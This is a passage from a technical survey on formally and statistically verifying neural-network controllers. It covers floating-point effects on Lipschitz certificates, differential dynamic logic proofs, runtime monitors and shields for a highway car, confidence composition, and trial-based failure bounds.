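*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measures how much rounding matters for networks that nobody has manipulated. It tests a certifier that is meant to guarantee that an image will keep its label if its pixels change by no more than a distance ε, called the radius. The certifier checks that the winning label's score leads every other score by more than Lε, where the Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the lead can change.

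Murray tested three ordinary image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic and found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search at the radii researchers normally use for these classifiers, 0.141 to 0.3, found no test image with a false certificate. With 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at radii up to 0.009.

Manipulating the weights caused ordinary test images to receive false certificates at the normal radii, and for one classifier the search refuted 7.9 per cent of all certificates. The manipulated classifiers lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The certifier could not detect the change, because the manipulation affected the rounding error and left the exact calculation almost the same.

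Murray's remedy is to bound the rounding error separately. Let E₁ bound its effect on the lead for every image within the radius, and E₂ its effect for the original image. Then

program's lead for a nearby image
≥ exact lead for that image − E₁
≥ exact lead for the original − Lε − E₁
≥ program's lead for the original − E₂ − Lε − E₁.

If the last line is positive, the program itself keeps the label.

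The method computes E₁ and E₂ layer by layer. Each layer magnifies the error it receives and adds some of its own. If u is the largest relative error of one operation, a sum of n products is off by at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, apart from a tiny allowance for numbers near zero. This bound holds for any order of addition. For 1,000 products, the bound is 0.006 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic but 63 per cent in 16-bit.

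In 32-bit arithmetic, accounting for rounding reduced the share of certified inputs by at most about six percentage points on five of the six main test networks. For handwritten digits, the share fell from 95.7 to 95.5 per cent. On the sixth network, a classifier for small colour photographs, it fell from 46 to 19 per cent, but comparing the program with a 64-bit run of the same network raised it to 33 per cent. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified nothing. It also certified nothing for the manipulated networks at the normal radii, so it issued no false certificates there.

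The method requires activation functions that do not round, such as ReLU, so it does not cover the tanh networks in the racing-car proofs. It also does not yet model accelerators that mix precisions. It still accounts for rounding more fully than most tools. Murray lists CORA, NNV and α,β-CROWN among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

Another approach is to verify the network's source code, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues gave eight software verifiers 912 small C programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to complete networks. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 per cent. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

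### Differential dynamic logic

These results concern single executions of a network. In a closed loop, rounding errors occur at every step, and a guarantee without a time limit must cover them all. Abate, Bessa and colleagues account for finite precision when constructing conventional controllers for linear plants (*Automated Formal Synthesis of Provably Safe Digital Controllers for Continuous Plants*). Teuber, Lohar and Beckert account for it in neural-network controllers (*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, 2025).

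Their method uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proofs about programs that interact with physical systems. In this logic, [α] Q means that Q is true after every possible run of the program α. A typical safety claim is

pre → [(ctl; env)*] post.

Here ctl is the controller, env contains the plant's differential equations, and the star stands for any number of repetitions. The claim is that if the system starts in a state that satisfies pre, post holds however many times the controller and plant alternate. The proof relies on an invariant set.

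In these proofs, ctl is usually a control envelope, which lists the permitted actions in each state without choosing among them. *CESAR* (2023), a paper on generating envelopes automatically, gives the example of a train that must stop before a certain point. The train may always brake, but it may accelerate only when far enough from that point. A method called VerSAILLE extends such proofs to neural networks. If a network verifier shows that the network chooses a permitted action in every state of the invariant set, the network is safe for unlimited time.

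VerSAILLE assumes exact arithmetic, and Teuber and colleagues show why this matters using the example of a robot at distance p from a wall. Every T seconds, the robot sets its speed v towards the wall. The envelope permits any v ≥ 0 with Tv ≤ p. This keeps the robot safe forever in exact arithmetic, but at the wall the only permitted speed is 0, so any positive error causes a collision. Stopping earlier does not help, because errors can still push the robot forward and it can never reverse. An envelope that allows reversing solves the problem.

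### A game between Demon and Angel

Teuber and colleagues define robustness as a game between two players. Demon makes the helpful choices and Angel the hostile ones. (The reversed names follow from the logic's conventions.) Each control cycle has four moves:

1. Angel alters the sensor reading by up to a fixed bound.
2. Demon chooses an action that the envelope permits for this reading.
3. Angel alters the action by up to another bound, which covers errors in computation and actuation.
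4. Angel makes any choices left open in the environment, such as how long the plant runs before the next cycle.

The envelope is robust if Demon can keep the system safe forever, whatever Angel does. A sufficient condition is that, for every state in the invariant set and every altered reading, some permitted action is still permitted in the true state after any allowed alteration. This condition contains no differential equations, and an algorithm can always decide whether it holds.

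A network has to meet a stricter condition, because it computes a single action without searching for alternatives. The action the plant receives must be one the envelope permits in the true state, for every state in the invariant set, every allowed reading error and every allowed output error. Checking the envelope first saves effort, because no network can pass if the envelope is not robust.

In the robot example, the simple formula v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10) replaces the network. The cycle lasts one second, and both the sensor and the speed can be off by up to 0.25. At the wall, the exact command is −0.5, which moves the robot away from the wall. If the sensor reads 0.25 too far, the command becomes −0.256, and the largest speed error raises the actual speed to −0.006, which is still away from the wall. With 10 in place of 9.5, the robot is provably safe in exact arithmetic, but the commanded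 speed at the wall is 0, which leaves no room for error.

The team implements its controllers in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as integers with the binary point in a set position. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practical soundness, because its rounding error can be bounded. For a 32-bit version of the robot's formula, a tool called Daisy computes an error bound of 0.00000537, about 47,000 times smaller than the allowed 0.25. This margin let the team shorten the numbers to at most 17 bits, which cut the computing time from 68 processor cycles to 30.

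### Cruise control and collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to two versions of adaptive cruise control and to two networks from the vertical collision-avoidance system VerticalCAS. One runs when the current advisory is "do not climb" and the other when it is "do not descend". For each network, the table shows the error bound for which it is provably safe, the verification time and the number of bits needed if all variables have the same length.

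| Network | Error bound | Verification, exact arithmetic | Verification, with errors | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous | 1.0 | 2 min | 9 min | 32 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 0.01 | 59 s | 1 min | 32 |
| VerticalCAS, do not climb | 25⁻³ (as printed) | 19 min | 27 min | 42 |
| VerticalCAS, do not descend | 25⁻³ (as printed) | 16 min | 19 min | 42 |

The continuous cruise-control network has 256 neurons and outputs the car's acceleration relative to the car ahead. Earlier work had proved the network safe for unlimited time, using an envelope that relied on the car braking with exactly its maximum force. That envelope was not robust, so the team had to revise it and prove the revised envelope safe before verifying the network.

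The other networks choose from a short list of actions. Near the boundary between two actions, any rounding error can change the choice, so a proof has to show that the choice changes only where the new action is also safe.

All these proofs still assume that the plant's equations are exact, and the continuous cruise-control and VerticalCAS studies allow errors only in the controller's output. The method also needs an envelope that someone has already proved safe. The generated code has a bound on its rounding error, but the team's network verifier relies on the tool nnenum, which Murray lists among those that do not account for rounding in their own calculations.

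### When a safety margin absorbs rounding

Any robust proof also covers rounding if its disturbance set is large enough and includes errors that act where rounding does. The set in the worked example includes such errors, because a push on the state has the same effect as an error in the command. The quadrotor proof in an earlier section covers only a sideways push, and rounding alters the rotor commands, so that proof does not automatically cover rounding.

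Rounding errors in sensor readings are negligible compared with physical errors. Storing a LiDAR distance between 1 and 2 metres as a 32-bit number changes it by at most 60 nanometres. On the racing car, ordinary readings were off by up to about 5 centimetres, almost a million times as much, and reflections caused errors of several metres.

For commands, the comparison depends on whether engineers use typical errors or guaranteed bounds. The competition's unicycle proof covers an acceleration error of 0.0001, and its controller has 500 neurons. If a network uses 32-bit arithmetic to add 500 products whose absolute values total 4, the rounding error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.00012. The actual error would probably be far smaller, but a proof cannot rely on that.

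Guaranteed bounds can be loose. For the cruise-control network, Daisy needed almost 32 bits per number to guarantee an output error of at most 1.0. That bound uses up the safety proof's whole error allowance, leaving none for imprecise braking. *Cost of Soundness in Mixed-Precision Tuning* (Isychev and Lohar, SPLASH 2025) also found tools with guaranteed bounds overly conservative, while tools that estimate errors from test runs exceeded the permitted error by up to nine orders of magnitude.

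If the margin exceeds a guaranteed bound on rounding error, engineers can treat the proof as covering the program's arithmetic. If there is no margin, as with the robot that cannot reverse, even the smallest error invalidates the proof. Typical rounding errors are no reassurance when a network comes from an untrusted source, because its maker may have designed it to behave differently once rounding occurs. A proof in exact arithmetic does not establish that such a network is safe unless there is also a guaranteed bound for the deployed program.

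## Checking the model while the system runs

The real system can exceed any bound that engineers choose before deployment. A runtime monitor checks at every step whether this has happened. If it has, the system switches to a fallback, which may be a simpler controller or a fixed action such as braking.

In the worked example, the plant follows x' = 1.1x + u + w, and the closed loop stays safe as long as |w| is at most 0.6. The monitor stores the state x and the command u, waits for the next state x', and computes the push w = x' − 1.1x − u. Suppose the state was 0.5, the command was −0.3 and the next state is 1.05. The push was then 1.05 − 0.55 + 0.3 = 0.8, which is above the 0.6 that the proof covers. The state is still within the limit of 1.2, but if the push continues, under the normal controller the next state will be 1.325. The command u = −1.1x would leave only the push, so the next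 state would be 0.8.

Switching to that command keeps the system safe here. If the same push had arrived at x = 1, the state would have jumped straight to 1.3, and the alarm would have come too late.

### Deriving the monitor from the proof

A test written for a model with several variables and differential equations can easily accept behaviour outside the proof. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) therefore derives the test from the proved model, a program in differential dynamic logic. For each variable x, ModelPlex adds a variable x⁺ for its value after a transition. It then uses the logic's proof rules to derive an arithmetic formula for whether the model can get from the old values to the new ones. While the system runs, a program inserts the recorded values into the formula. If the formula is true, the model allows the transition, so the proof covers it.

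Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate this with a toy car whose position p must stay positive. The controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds. The proved envelope permits any velocity with p + Tv > 0, and the derived test is

p⁺ = p and p + Tv⁺ > 0 and t⁺ = 0,

where t is a clock that the controller resets. At p = 2 metres with T = 0.5 seconds, a command of −3 metres per second passes, because the car can get no closer than 0.5 metres. A command of −5 fails.

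A controller monitor tests each command before the plant receives it, so it can prevent an unsafe action, but the test is reliable only if the plant model is accurate. A plant monitor tests that model by comparing the new state with the states the model allows. For example, if the toy car is at position p with velocity v, its position after time t should be p + vt. But a plant monitor tests only transitions that have already happened, and passing now does not show that the next step will pass.

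With real sensors, the equality p⁺ = p + vt would almost never hold exactly, so a usable plant monitor needs a tolerance. In the worked example, suppose each reading of the state can be off by up to 0.05. The computed push can then be wrong by up to 0.05 + 1.1 · 0.05 = 0.105. To catch every push above 0.6, the monitor needs an alarm threshold of 0.495, but harmless pushes as small as 0.39 can then set it off. A threshold of 0.705 prevents false alarms, but only pushes of at least 0.81 are then certain to trigger the alarm.

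In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), Mitsch and Platzer make the derived formulas robust to sensor uncertainty and actuator disturbance, and prove safety for systems with fallback controllers that react to a failed test. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues extend the proof to the executable program, which they ran on ordinary robot hardware. The remaining assumption is that the physical surroundings behave as modelled, which the plant monitors test while the robot runs.

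### The highway study

Prebet and colleagues applied these methods to a challenge problem from the ABZ 2025 conference, in which a neural network drives a car on a highway. Their model has two cars of length L in a single lane, with speeds between 0 and V. The other car may choose any acceleration within its limits at any time. The controlled car reacts at least once every T seconds and can always decelerate at a rate of at least b, while the other car can decelerate at a rate of up to B.

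When the controlled car is behind, it is safe if it would still stop short after both cars brake:

x_e + v_e²/(2b) + L < x_o + v_o²/(2B),

where x_e and v_e are its position and speed, and x_o and v_o are those of the car ahead. Braking is always permitted in such a state. Choosing an acceleration a is permitted if the condition will still hold at the next reaction, which adds

(a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + v_e T)

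to the left side, unless the car would stop before then. Take two cars at 30 metres per second, with b = B = 5 metres per second squared, L = 5 metres and T = 1 second. The controlled car may hold its speed if the positions are more than 35 metres apart, but may accelerate at 5 metres per second squared only if they are more than 70 metres apart.

The theorem prover KeYmaera X confirmed that a controller obeying these rules never causes a collision, however long the trip. It also confirmed the matching result for a controlled car that is ahead. Checking all the proofs takes about three minutes. The work on networks covers only a controlled car that is behind.

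The network has two layers of 256 neurons and chooses between braking, idling and accelerating. Prebet and colleagues trained it in highway-env, the simulator supplied with the challenge, and used the derived formula in three ways. A monitor replaces any action the formula forbids with braking. A shield picks the permitted action that the network rates highest. They also used VerSAILLE, the method from the previous section, to check the network against the formula in advance.

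The table shows results from 1,000 simulated runs in each setting, all starting from states where a collision can be avoided. The reward is the simulator's score for good driving. In the "emergency braking" setting, the car ahead brakes hard and the controlled car has only its minimum braking power.

| Traffic | Network alone: reward, crashes | Monitored | Shielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 17.63, 0% | 16.72, 0% | 17.63, 0% |
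| Emergency braking | 5.44, 99.6% | 16.47, 0% | 16.47, 0% |

Prebet and colleagues tried to verify a network that had looked perfect in default traffic, and the verifier found 14,917 regions of counterexamples in 3.6 hours. Simulations starting from these regions produced 538 crashes in default traffic and 3,593 with emergency braking. Braking would have avoided all 538 of the crashes in default traffic. The monitor prevented crashes in the test runs even though the network was far from verifiable, which is a strong practical argument for monitoring. It reduced the reward by about 5 per cent in default traffic, where hardly any of its interventions can have been necessary. The shield did not measurably reduce the reward there, because it can fall back on idling.

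They then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, on traffic in which cars often made emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 emergency-braking runs. Verification, this time with two to five cars, still found 11,059 counterexample regions. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 with emergency braking.

### A simulator that did not match the model

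In 181 of the default runs and 40 of the emergency-braking runs, the car crashed even when it braked as hard as it could, although the proof guarantees that such braking prevents a crash. Numerical error in the simulator, which advances the cars in short time steps (Euler's method), caused these crashes. They disappeared when the simulator took 100 steps per second instead of 10, while nearly all the crashes caused by the network remained.

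This was one of several differences between the simulator and the written specification. In the specification, "brake" means that the car slows down, but in the simulator's supplied configuration it lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a simple controller then adjusts the car's speed towards that target. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 therefore speeds up to 15 when told to brake. Prebet and colleagues had to change this setting and retrain before any of their conditions applied.

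The other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers developed to study congestion, and they rarely brake hard in the simulator. The controlled car always has full braking power in training, but the specification allows for less. Prebet and colleagues also suspect that the simulator draws its starting positions from a small part of the permitted range. A network can do very well under these conditions without learning to keep its distance.

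The team had to weaken the plant monitor most. Shielding normally checks the network's actions only while the plant behaves as modelled, and the simulator diverged from the model so widely that the shield would have been inactive in most states. The team therefore dropped the test on transitions and kept only a test of whether braking still works from the current state. They had to relax this test too, because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the range from 0 to V.

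The study provides good evidence for controller monitors and almost none for plant monitors. Prebet and colleagues write that the monitor and the shield "provably" avoid the crashes, but the proof is about the model, and the spurious crashes show that the simulator can depart from the model. The zero crashes in 1,000 runs are an experimental result. For starts like those in the test, this result puts the crash rate below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

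The team assumed throughout that the model was right and the simulator was wrong. They had a written specification to justify this, but acknowledge that one may not always exist.

### Recomputing the reachable set on the move

A proof made in advance cannot account for unknown obstacles. In *Case Study: Runtime Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled System*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) therefore repeat the reachability analysis during the drive. They simulated a TurtleBot with LiDAR making a left turn between walls. A network with two layers of 64 neurons, trained without obstacles, steers the robot.

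Every 0.2 seconds, POLAR-Express, a faster successor to POLAR, computes the set of positions the robot could reach over the next ten steps under the network's control. If this set overlaps an obstacle that the LiDAR has detected, a conventional controller takes over and steers the robot around the obstacle. POLAR-Express keeps analysing the network, which resumes control once its reachable set is clear. If each step lasts 0.2 seconds, like the cycle, the analysis covers the next 2 seconds, during which the robot can drive at most 44 centimetres.

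The 2020 racing-car proof took hundreds of hours for 7 seconds of driving. The TurtleBot analysis can run in a fraction of a second because it starts from one estimated state instead of a range, looks only a short way ahead, and gives the network a position and heading instead of raw LiDAR distances. It still had little time to spare. With 15 steps the computation took 0.26 seconds, and with 10 steps only Taylor models up to degree 3 met the deadline on average, so individual computations may still have overrun.

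Looking further ahead also made the robot more cautious. With a 10-step horizon, it spent 21 seconds, or 27 per cent of the trip, under the avoidance controller. With a 30-step horizon, this rose to 29 seconds, or 32 per cent, and the trip took about 89 seconds instead of 78. Some of the extra caution comes from over-approximation of the reachable sets, which increases with the horizon.

Yang and colleagues show paths in which the robot avoids one or several obstacles, but they give no collision rate. Their method does not assume that the obstacles are known in advance. It still uses equations of motion with no disturbance and treats the estimated position as exact, so an error in either could make a "clear" result wrong.

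### Attaching a probability to each assumption

A few noisy readings may fit both a healthy vehicle and a faulty one, and a yes-or-no test doesn't show this ambiguity. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) have each monitor estimate the probability that its assumption holds. They then combine these estimates into one confidence that the proof applies.

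The monitors have to be calibrated, so that when a monitor outputs 0.8, its assumption holds 80 per cent of the time. Raw outputs are rarely calibrated. Ruchkin and colleagues correct them with Platt scaling, which converts an output m to its log-odds, log(m/(1 − m)), applies a linear function and converts the result back to a probability. They fit the linear function to runs in which they know whether the assumption held, and can penalise overconfidence more heavily than excessive caution.

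If a proof needs two independent assumptions, the probability that both hold is the product of their probabilities. Monitor confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 therefore combine to 0.72. Squaring the product gives a more cautious 0.52. A weighted average falls between 0.8 and 0.9, which is too high when both assumptions are necessary. Ruchkin and colleagues also tried logistic regression and a Bayesian update, which use data recorded with both monitors running to learn how to combine their outputs.

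They describe independence as a conservative assumption unless the violations share a cause. That is true of redundant sensors, where one working sensor is enough. If two sensors each work 90 per cent of the time, independence implies that at least one works 99 per cent of the time, but if they always fail together the true figure is 90 per cent. The effect is reversed when two assumptions must both hold. If each holds 90 per cent of the time and they always fail together, then both hold 90 per cent of the time, and the 81 per cent implied by independence is too conservative.

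The proof shows that the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so the combined confidence overestimates the probability of safety by no more than it overestimates the probability that the assumptions hold. The guaranteed limit on that overestimate is loose. Even for two perfectly calibrated monitors, the theorem only guarantees that the product of their confidences is at most 0.25 too high.

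Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method in 2,002 runs of Mountain Car and 194 runs of a detailed simulation of an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. In the underwater test, a fin had a 33 per cent chance of getting stuck. In both tests, one monitor estimates whether the vehicle is in a state that the proof covers, and the other tests whether recent readings fit the equations of motion. The ranking score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment gets a higher confidence than an unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. The overestimate is the largest amount, across ten confidence bins, by which confidence exceeded the actual frequency of safe outcomes.

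| Monitor | Mountain Car: ranking | Overestimate | Underwater vehicle: ranking | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Dynamics monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Product squared | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | −0.04 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
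| Bayesian update | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

Every combination ranked moments better than either monitor alone, and the simple product did well without any joint data. But a score of 0.78 means that about one pair in five is ranked in the wrong order. Penalising overconfidence more heavily barely helped the product on Mountain Car, because the dynamics monitor became less reliable where its confidence was above 90 per cent. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such confidences as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety. The calibration also depends on how often faults occurred in the data. If fins stick far less often at sea than in the data, where they stuck in a third of runs, the same readings should give a higher confidence.

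### Whether the fallback can still save the system

An alarm is useful only if the fallback is safe from the state in which the alarm occurs. Engineers can plan for this by leaving room for the first violation. Suppose the alarm in the worked example is set at 0.4 instead of 0.6, and the readings are accurate. As long as pushes stay below 0.4, a state that starts within 0.8 of zero remains there. A first violating push of up to 0.8 then takes it to 1.2 at most, and the command u = −1.1x keeps it within 0.8 from then on. Monitoring therefore helps, because the normal controller could not withstand repeated pushes of 0.8. But the result still depends on no push exceeding 0.8 and on the plant's factor being 1.1.

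A moving vehicle can need a lot of room to stop. In the model from the 2020 hallway trials, the racing car drives at 2.4 metres per second. If the fallback only cuts the throttle, the car rolls almost another 1.5 metres, so a monitor that detected missing LiDAR rays 1 metre from a wall would not prevent a crash.

The fallback can also fail for a reason that no monitor has had a chance to detect. For example, the highway car that holds its speed 35 metres behind another might have worn brakes that deliver 4 metres per second squared instead of 5. If the car ahead brakes and the controlled car reacts a second later, the controlled car needs 142.5 metres to stop but has only 120. If it had not braked hard before, every earlier transition would have passed the test.

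Yang and colleagues assume that their avoidance controller is safe, but note that it could lead the robot into states from which the network cannot recover. Some systems have no obvious safe action. An aircraft, for example, cannot stop in the air. Prebet and colleagues cite the lack of an obvious fallback as a reason to verify the network in advance.

Even when a system can stop, stopping can cause harm. A monitor that runs ten checks a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of a thousand will raise one every 100 seconds on average. A car that braked hard that often on a highway would endanger the traffic behind it.

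## Adding trials of the whole system

A trial of the complete system exposes it to every kind of modelling error at once, including those that no monitor checks for. The trial requires no equations, only a reliable way to tell whether a run was safe.

### What failure-free runs establish

If a system fails in a share p of its runs, it completes n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n safe runs:

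p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the scenario bound for fitted uncertainty sets, applied to failures. For large n it is close to 3/n. The table also gives the driving time, assuming each run takes 7 seconds, as in the racing-car trials.

| Runs, all safe | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Driving time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 70 seconds |
| 299 | 1% | 35 minutes |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 5.8 hours |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 2.4 days |
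| about 3 million | one in a million | 243 days |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed for a bound of 0.1 per cent from 2,995 to about 4,740. If engineers repair the controller after a failure, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider such testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000. They require that test cases occur with exactly the same probabilities as in real operation and that the check that decides whether a run succeeded is correct.

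### Independence and representativeness

Runs that share a cause of failure are not independent. Suppose a car completes 1,000 safe runs on each of three days, but each day's weather alone determines whether it crashes. The engineers then have three independent observations, not 3,000, and the upper bound on the crash probability is 63 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

If trials do not represent real operation, the bound they give does not apply to it, as the racing car shows. With the hallway's reflective surfaces covered, the controller DDPG 64, no. 1 crashed in one of ten runs, which gives an upper bound of 39 per cent on its crash rate. In the unmodified hallway it crashed in all ten.

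Choosing a controller by its test results also weakens the bound. A controller that crashes in 26 per cent of runs has a 5 per cent chance of completing ten runs safely. If engineers test twelve such controllers, the chance that at least one completes all ten runs safely is 46 per cent. They can avoid the problem by choosing a controller first and then testing it on fresh runs.

### Scoring whole trajectories

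Conformal prediction, which earlier sections used to bound perception errors, can also test complete runs. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, apply it to a simulated car that must pass three obstacles and reach a target area. The state is the car's position and heading, and a neural network sets its speed and turn rate. They score each run in four steps.

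1. Plan a path that would succeed without disturbances.
2. Around each planned state, draw a box that stays inside the permitted area and clear of every obstacle.
3. Simulate a run with disturbances and record how far the car is from its box at each step. At the final step, record its distance from the target area instead.
4. Add up these distances.

A score of zero means the car stayed in every box and reached the target. The test is strict, since a car can leave its box without hitting anything.

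Xu and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs from each of three starting regions, and all of them scored zero. For a coverage of 99.9 per cent, the rank formula gives the largest of the 1,000 scores, which is zero. A new run from the same region should therefore score zero with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. The group repeated the test with one starting region enlarged by 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and again every run scored zero.

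As with the perception bounds, the 99.9 per cent is an average over calibration sets. A controller that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 without a failure, so a perfect record does not rule out that failure rate. Applied to the same runs, the zero-failure formula gives a more cautious upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. Every score was zero, so the scores contain no more information than a count of successes. Scores that recorded how close the car came to the edge of its box would also have given a safety margin from the same runs.

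Xu and colleagues assume that the runs are independent. They drew the starting states uniformly from each region and drew a new random disturbance at every step. These disturbances were up to three times as large as the bound in their problem statement, which makes the test harder. But like the simulations of Akella and colleagues, the test leaves out steady errors. (The printed coordinates place one starting point inside an obstacle and another outside the permitted area, so they are probably misprints.)

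Each simulated run took about 0.025 seconds. At that speed, 3 million runs would take less than a day. More simulation could easily have tightened the bound, but it would not have shown whether a real car behaves like the simulated one.

### What a symbolic proof would add

Lindemann and colleagues distinguish exhaustive verification, which checks all possible behaviours of a system, from statistical verification, which covers a chosen share of them. Xu and colleagues describe their conformal test as formal verification, but it is statistical. They did not attempt a symbolic proof because they consider reachability tools impractical over many time steps.

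That judgement may be too pessimistic for this example. Three tools in the 2026 competition verified the unicycle, a similar car model with four state variables and a disturbance. Xu and colleagues had already computed a chain of state sets in which, from every state in one set, at least one allowed command leads to the next set whatever the disturbance. One could prove separately for each step that the network always chooses such a command, and together these proofs would cover every start in the first set. The group trained the network to meet this condition, but only at 70 sample points per step.

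The worked example shows how much a random test can miss. The closed loop was x' = (0.5 + d)x + w, with |d| ≤ 0.2, |w| ≤ 0.4 and starting states between −1 and 1. In the worst case, the state passes the limit of 1.2 at the third step. If the starting state is drawn uniformly at random, and d and w are redrawn uniformly at each step, the state passes the limit then in about one run in ten trillion. If d and w are instead drawn once per run, it does so in about two runs in a million. In either case, a thousand simulated runs would almost certainly miss the problem, whereas a reachability analysis finds it at once.

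Trials on the real system, by contrast, can reveal modelling errors that nobody suspected. Suppose the proof succeeds for |w| ≤ 0.3, but the real plant always has d = 0.2 and a steady push of 0.4. The proof does not apply to this plant, and 2.8 per cent of three-step runs break the limit. A hundred trials would include at least one such failure with a probability of 94 per cent.

A probabilistic guarantee can still depend entirely on a model. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports that, under its model of the aircraft's motion, a neural collision-avoidance policy leads to a near mid-air collision with a probability below 0.0605.

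### Allowing for a difference between simulator and reality

Engineers often have many simulated runs and few real ones. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, widen a bound computed in simulation so that it holds whenever the real distribution is within a stated distance of the simulated one.

Their experiments use the total variation distance, τ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Take as the event that a run's score is at most b. Then

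P_real(score ≤ b) ≥ P_sim(score ≤ b) − τ.

To guarantee that a bound holds in at least 80 per cent of real runs when τ = 0.15, engineers therefore need one that holds in 95 per cent of simulated runs. With m calibration runs and an accepted failure level of α, the rank of the chosen score rises from (m + 1)(1 − α) to (m + 1)(1 − α + τ), both rounded up. For 10,000 runs, a guarantee of 77 per cent and τ = 0.225, the rank rises from 7,701 to 9,951.

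The correction is impossible if the distance τ is at least α, because the required rank exceeds the number of runs. A 95 per cent guarantee therefore requires τ to be below 0.05.

Hashemi and colleagues use prediction error as the score. They train a network to predict a complete trajectory from its starting state, compute a set containing every prediction with a reachability tool, and enlarge that set by the corrected error bound. The method needs simulator runs but not the system's equations.

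The tests used a hovering quadcopter with twelve state variables and a neural-network controller, and an unstable oscillator with two state variables. The "real" systems were also simulations, with more random noise than the simulations used for calibration.

| System | Noise variance, relative to calibration | Distance allowed | Distance estimated | Guaranteed | Runs within corrected error bound | Runs within uncorrected bound |
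|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 1.8 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter | 2.2 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Oscillator | 1.9 | 0.225 | 0.21 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

Without the correction, all three error bounds covered fewer runs than guaranteed. This did not affect the final result for the quadcopter, because its reachable sets were loose enough to contain every test run. For the oscillator, the reachable set contained 95.9 per cent of the runs with the correction and 56.5 per cent without it.

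### Where the distance comes from

Hashemi and colleagues estimated each distance from 300,000 trajectories. They compared only the distributions of the errors, one number per run, which is enough for the guarantee and much easier than comparing whole trajectories with hundreds of numbers each. But engineers with that many runs of the real system would not need the correction, because they could calibrate on those runs directly. For a guarantee of 95 per cent, 19 runs would be enough.

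When real runs are scarce, the distance has to be estimated roughly or set by judgement. If the chosen value is too small, the guarantee that actually holds is lower than the stated one by the size of the error, and the error can't be detected from the simulated data. For example, a bound that covers 95 per cent of simulated runs guarantees 80 per cent at a distance of 0.15, but only 65 per cent if the true distance is 0.30.

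The distance also measures only how often conditions differ and ignores the size of the difference. In the earlier example, calibration was done in dry conditions and one run in ten was in rain. The distance is then at most 0.1 however badly the camera performs in rain, so the correction allows for a failure rate of 15 per cent, close to the true worst case of 14.5. But if the errors always lie between 0.10 and 0.11 in simulation and between 0.12 and 0.13 in reality, the distance is 1, the largest possible. The correction then gives no guarantee, although adding 0.02 to the error bound would be enough.

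The method is more defensible when used to find how large a shift the system can tolerate. If a safety proof succeeds with an error bound that covers 99.9 per cent of simulated runs, and the proof's other assumptions hold, then at least 95 per cent of real runs are safe for any distance of up to 0.049 between the simulated and real distributions.

### Checking a model in a new environment

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, use trials to decide how much to trust an existing proof in a new place, instead of assuming a distance in advance. Their method has three steps.

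1. Divide the possible states into cells, and use recorded runs to find a range for each probability in the model, such as the chance that a camera places the car in the wrong cell. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model whose transition probabilities are ranges instead of single values.
2. Use a model checker to compute the highest probability, β, that a run breaks the safety requirement for any values in those ranges.
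3. Collect runs in the new environment and use them to update a prior belief about its probabilities. Then compute the probability, 1 − γ, that they all lie within the model's ranges.

The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, a run in the new environment is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

To illustrate the third step with a single range, suppose the model allows up to 5 per cent of images to produce a large error, and engineers start by considering every error rate equally likely. If 2 of 100 independent images from the new environment produce large errors, the probability that the true rate is at most 5 per cent is 89 per cent. If 8 do, the probability is 7 per cent. The proof's value of β is the same in both cases, but in the second there is little reason to believe that it applies.

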